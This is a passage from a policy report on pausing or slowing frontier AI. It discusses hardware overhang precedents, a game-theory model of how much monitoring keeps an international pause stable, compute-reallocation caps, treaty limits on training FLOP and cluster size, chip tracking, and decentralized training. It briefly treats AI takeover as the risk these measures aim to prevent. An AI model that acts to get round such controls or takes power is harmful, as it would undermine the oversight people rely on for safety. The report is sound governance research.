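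Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that building a steady stream of smarter AIs as early as possible would teach people how to make them safe. Nobody knows how to train an AI that reliably cares about what its developers want.

A pause might reduce the supply of chips even if it didn't regulate them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by Jeffrey Heninger, notes that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs. If companies could no longer build better models, chip makers would sell less and improve their products more slowly. Investors and students might also leave a field that a government had just shut down, and students would be slow to return.

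This effect is probably smaller now than when Heninger wrote, because AI companies use so much of their computing to serve customers. A pause that stopped training but let people keep using existing models would leave much of the demand for chips in place.

### The search for precedents

Heninger also looked for overhangs in other technologies, in cases where an external event such as a war or a law halted progress while one of the technology's main inputs kept improving. If the overhang argument applies generally, progress should have jumped back toward its old trend after the interruption ended. He checked several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress, and found no clear example.

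The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and it didn't rise much again until 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Record-breaking cars attract little money, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted the jet engine sooner.

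Fiber-optic cables fit the expected pattern better on a graph, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. But the pause came from the engineering itself, because the next generation of cables needed three separate changes to work together, which took longer than usual. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the forum version of the post, includes a discussion of the US Navy's tonnage between the world wars as another partial case. But the other great powers' navies showed nothing similar, and tonnage mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend.

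Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is a rare ban that a government completely reversed. Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Bans are usually lifted only in part. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, if it resumed at all.

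His search is a good reason to doubt that overhangs always follow pauses, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Very few technologies have an input that grows 2.5-fold or more per year. Sudden, complete interruptions that were later completely lifted have also been rare, so history provides few real tests.

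How a pause ends could matter more than these precedents. If a government lifts all its restrictions on one day, it allows a jump that it could avoid by raising a limit gradually. Altman's essay suggests that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

### Growing compute can undermine the pause itself

If only one country pauses, others can catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Gan estimates that a country six months behind would take twice as long, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

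A joint pause avoids that problem, but both countries' compute keeps growing while their models stay as they are. If the country that is behind secretly resumes research, it can then catch up faster, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

Gan then asks when a country would rather keep the agreement than break it. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep it, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds in time. A secret advance that the other country discovers in time leads to a race. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating stops being worthwhile when

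3.2 − 2.2 × *p* = 2.5

which gives *p* ≈ 32%. The less time there is, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach that probability. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from avoiding a race. The table measures monitoring by how many times per month, on average, it would discover a secret program.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed | Most that each country will pay for |
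|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts at least until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Committing both countries to the same amount of safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

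These dates are no more reliable than the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones from the takeoff model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The general mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates, and it also strengthens the case for including chips in a pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9, and if compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking.

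### Moving compute from research to customers

The AI Futures Project proposed a milder approach in November 2026. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies keep all their chips but use fewer of them to improve AI. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research that makes models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest goes to safety research and to programs that watch for misuse.

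Other companies would have to believe that a company was using its chips as it claimed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026, the version on the plan's site) therefore asks companies to log every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The hardest part is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research, since much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any job that does both as capabilities research.

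Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of the company's compute divides research compute by 4.3. If total compute quadruples every year, research compute returns to its old level after a little more than 12 months. Research continues in the meantime, so the true delay could be shorter. A fixed percentage can have little effect. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1, because total compute keeps growing.

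The plan also leaves an overhang. A company that dropped the 15% cap could move its chips back to research and almost immediately have 4.3 times as much research compute, which would roughly double the pace of research under the square-root rule. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. Unlike a full pause, their plan lets companies keep earning money from their chips, which is a large practical advantage.

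Companies have not yet agreed to anything like it. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

### Limits on training and on clusters

A limit on computing can apply to the total FLOP of a training run or to the speed of the hardware. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, propose both for a treaty led by the United States and China:

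| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits on training and on clusters reinforce each other. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most ordinary computer users.

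The limit of 10^24 FLOP is very strict. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much, and even DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, used about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

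Better software would gradually reduce this safety margin. This report's central estimate for training a human-level AI with today's software is 10^29 FLOP, or 100,000 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If software keeps reducing the computation needed threefold each year, the requirement will fall to the limit in about ten and a half years. If the reduction is tenfold each year, it will take five years. Starting from the low estimate of 10^28 FLOP, it would take about eight years at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms and let the treaty's members change the thresholds.

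A completely different kind of AI could eliminate the margin much sooner. The commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* worried that a pause on large language models would push researchers toward other designs, and suggested much lower limits for any design that improves faster with compute.

Limits on training also do little about an overhang once a human-level AI exists, so a rule has to cover the total speed of the hardware running AI as well. Suppose no operator may run AI on more than 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, each operator could run 100,000 copies, compared with the millions that the largest companies could run today. If better software halves the computing speed each copy needs, the same rule allows 200,000 copies.

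### Why the limits depend on concentrated hardware

Governments can enforce such rules only if they know who has the chips, and so far the industry is concentrated enough to make that fairly easy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and governments could stop production if necessary. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production.

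Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data, which already link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. With mandatory reporting, governments could trace more chips to their owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement gets harder as the computing needed for a dangerous AI falls, because more people can afford it. Monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips should still work at lower thresholds, but at greater expense. Accounting for all the older chips is the part most likely to fail. This is a reason to start keeping records early, while a dangerous AI still needs a lot of computing.

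Training over the internet weakens the assumption that a large training run needs a large data center. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two cases. When one company links several of its data centers, regulators still have a company to deal with. When volunteers pool their machines without a central organizer, there may be nobody to hold responsible and no single place to shut the system down. Kryś and colleagues say that no training network had become fully decentralized when they wrote, though some developers were aiming for it.

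For now, concentration seems to matter more than these new methods. The largest training runs over the internet are probably about 2,000 times smaller than the largest centralized ones. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, but it would still have needed approval. Each participant had at least eight B200 chips, roughly 20 H100-equivalents, which would have to be in a monitored facility.

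In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that fears about scattered training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, even across several sites, and governments can keep track of that many. The article warns that this could change as reinforcement learning grows, since machines doing it need to exchange updates less often. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any improvement volunteers make. They therefore think export controls on chips will remain useful.

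### If a gaming card is enough

All of this assumes that a dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Byrnes argues that if an RTX 4090 can run a human-level AI, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a single gaming card would also be enough to train one. He expects this to require a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain, and he doesn't think language models will reach human level.

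An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the amount at which Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval. If Byrnes is right, limits on training computation would not cover the most dangerous projects. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known. He thinks knowing where the large data centers are would then help only a little. Slowing the discovery of the method would help more, but he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results.

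But nobody has shown that such a method exists. The limits are more useful than Byrnes suggests if language models, or something else that needs about as much computing, reach human level first. They would also be of some use if the new method came later, because until then they would slow the companies most likely to build superhuman AI.

There is also an argument that cheap human-level AI would be less dangerous than it sounds. An AI with more hardware will almost always be more capable, so if one gaming card can run a human-level AI, a large company could run something far stronger. By Byrnes's estimate, OpenAI's roughly 7 million H100-equivalents could run nearly 90 million copies for every copy on a home computer. On this view, the danger depends on the balance between careful large organizations and careless small ones, and limits that hold back the large ones might make things worse.

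In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that large organizations may not use their advantage to protect anyone. He compares the situation to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which powerful governments have failed to ban and have sometimes funded. Some harms also depend on what an attacker can do in absolute terms. If one human-level AI could cause a pandemic, 90 million better ones elsewhere would help only if people had already used them to build defenses, such as faster vaccine development and earlier detection of outbreaks.

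The balance of power therefore matters most where defenders can respond after an attack begins, as they often can with computer intrusions. It offers less protection where one successful attack does irreversible damage. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on making society resilient to widely available AI, which would be useful even if Byrnes's estimate is far too low.
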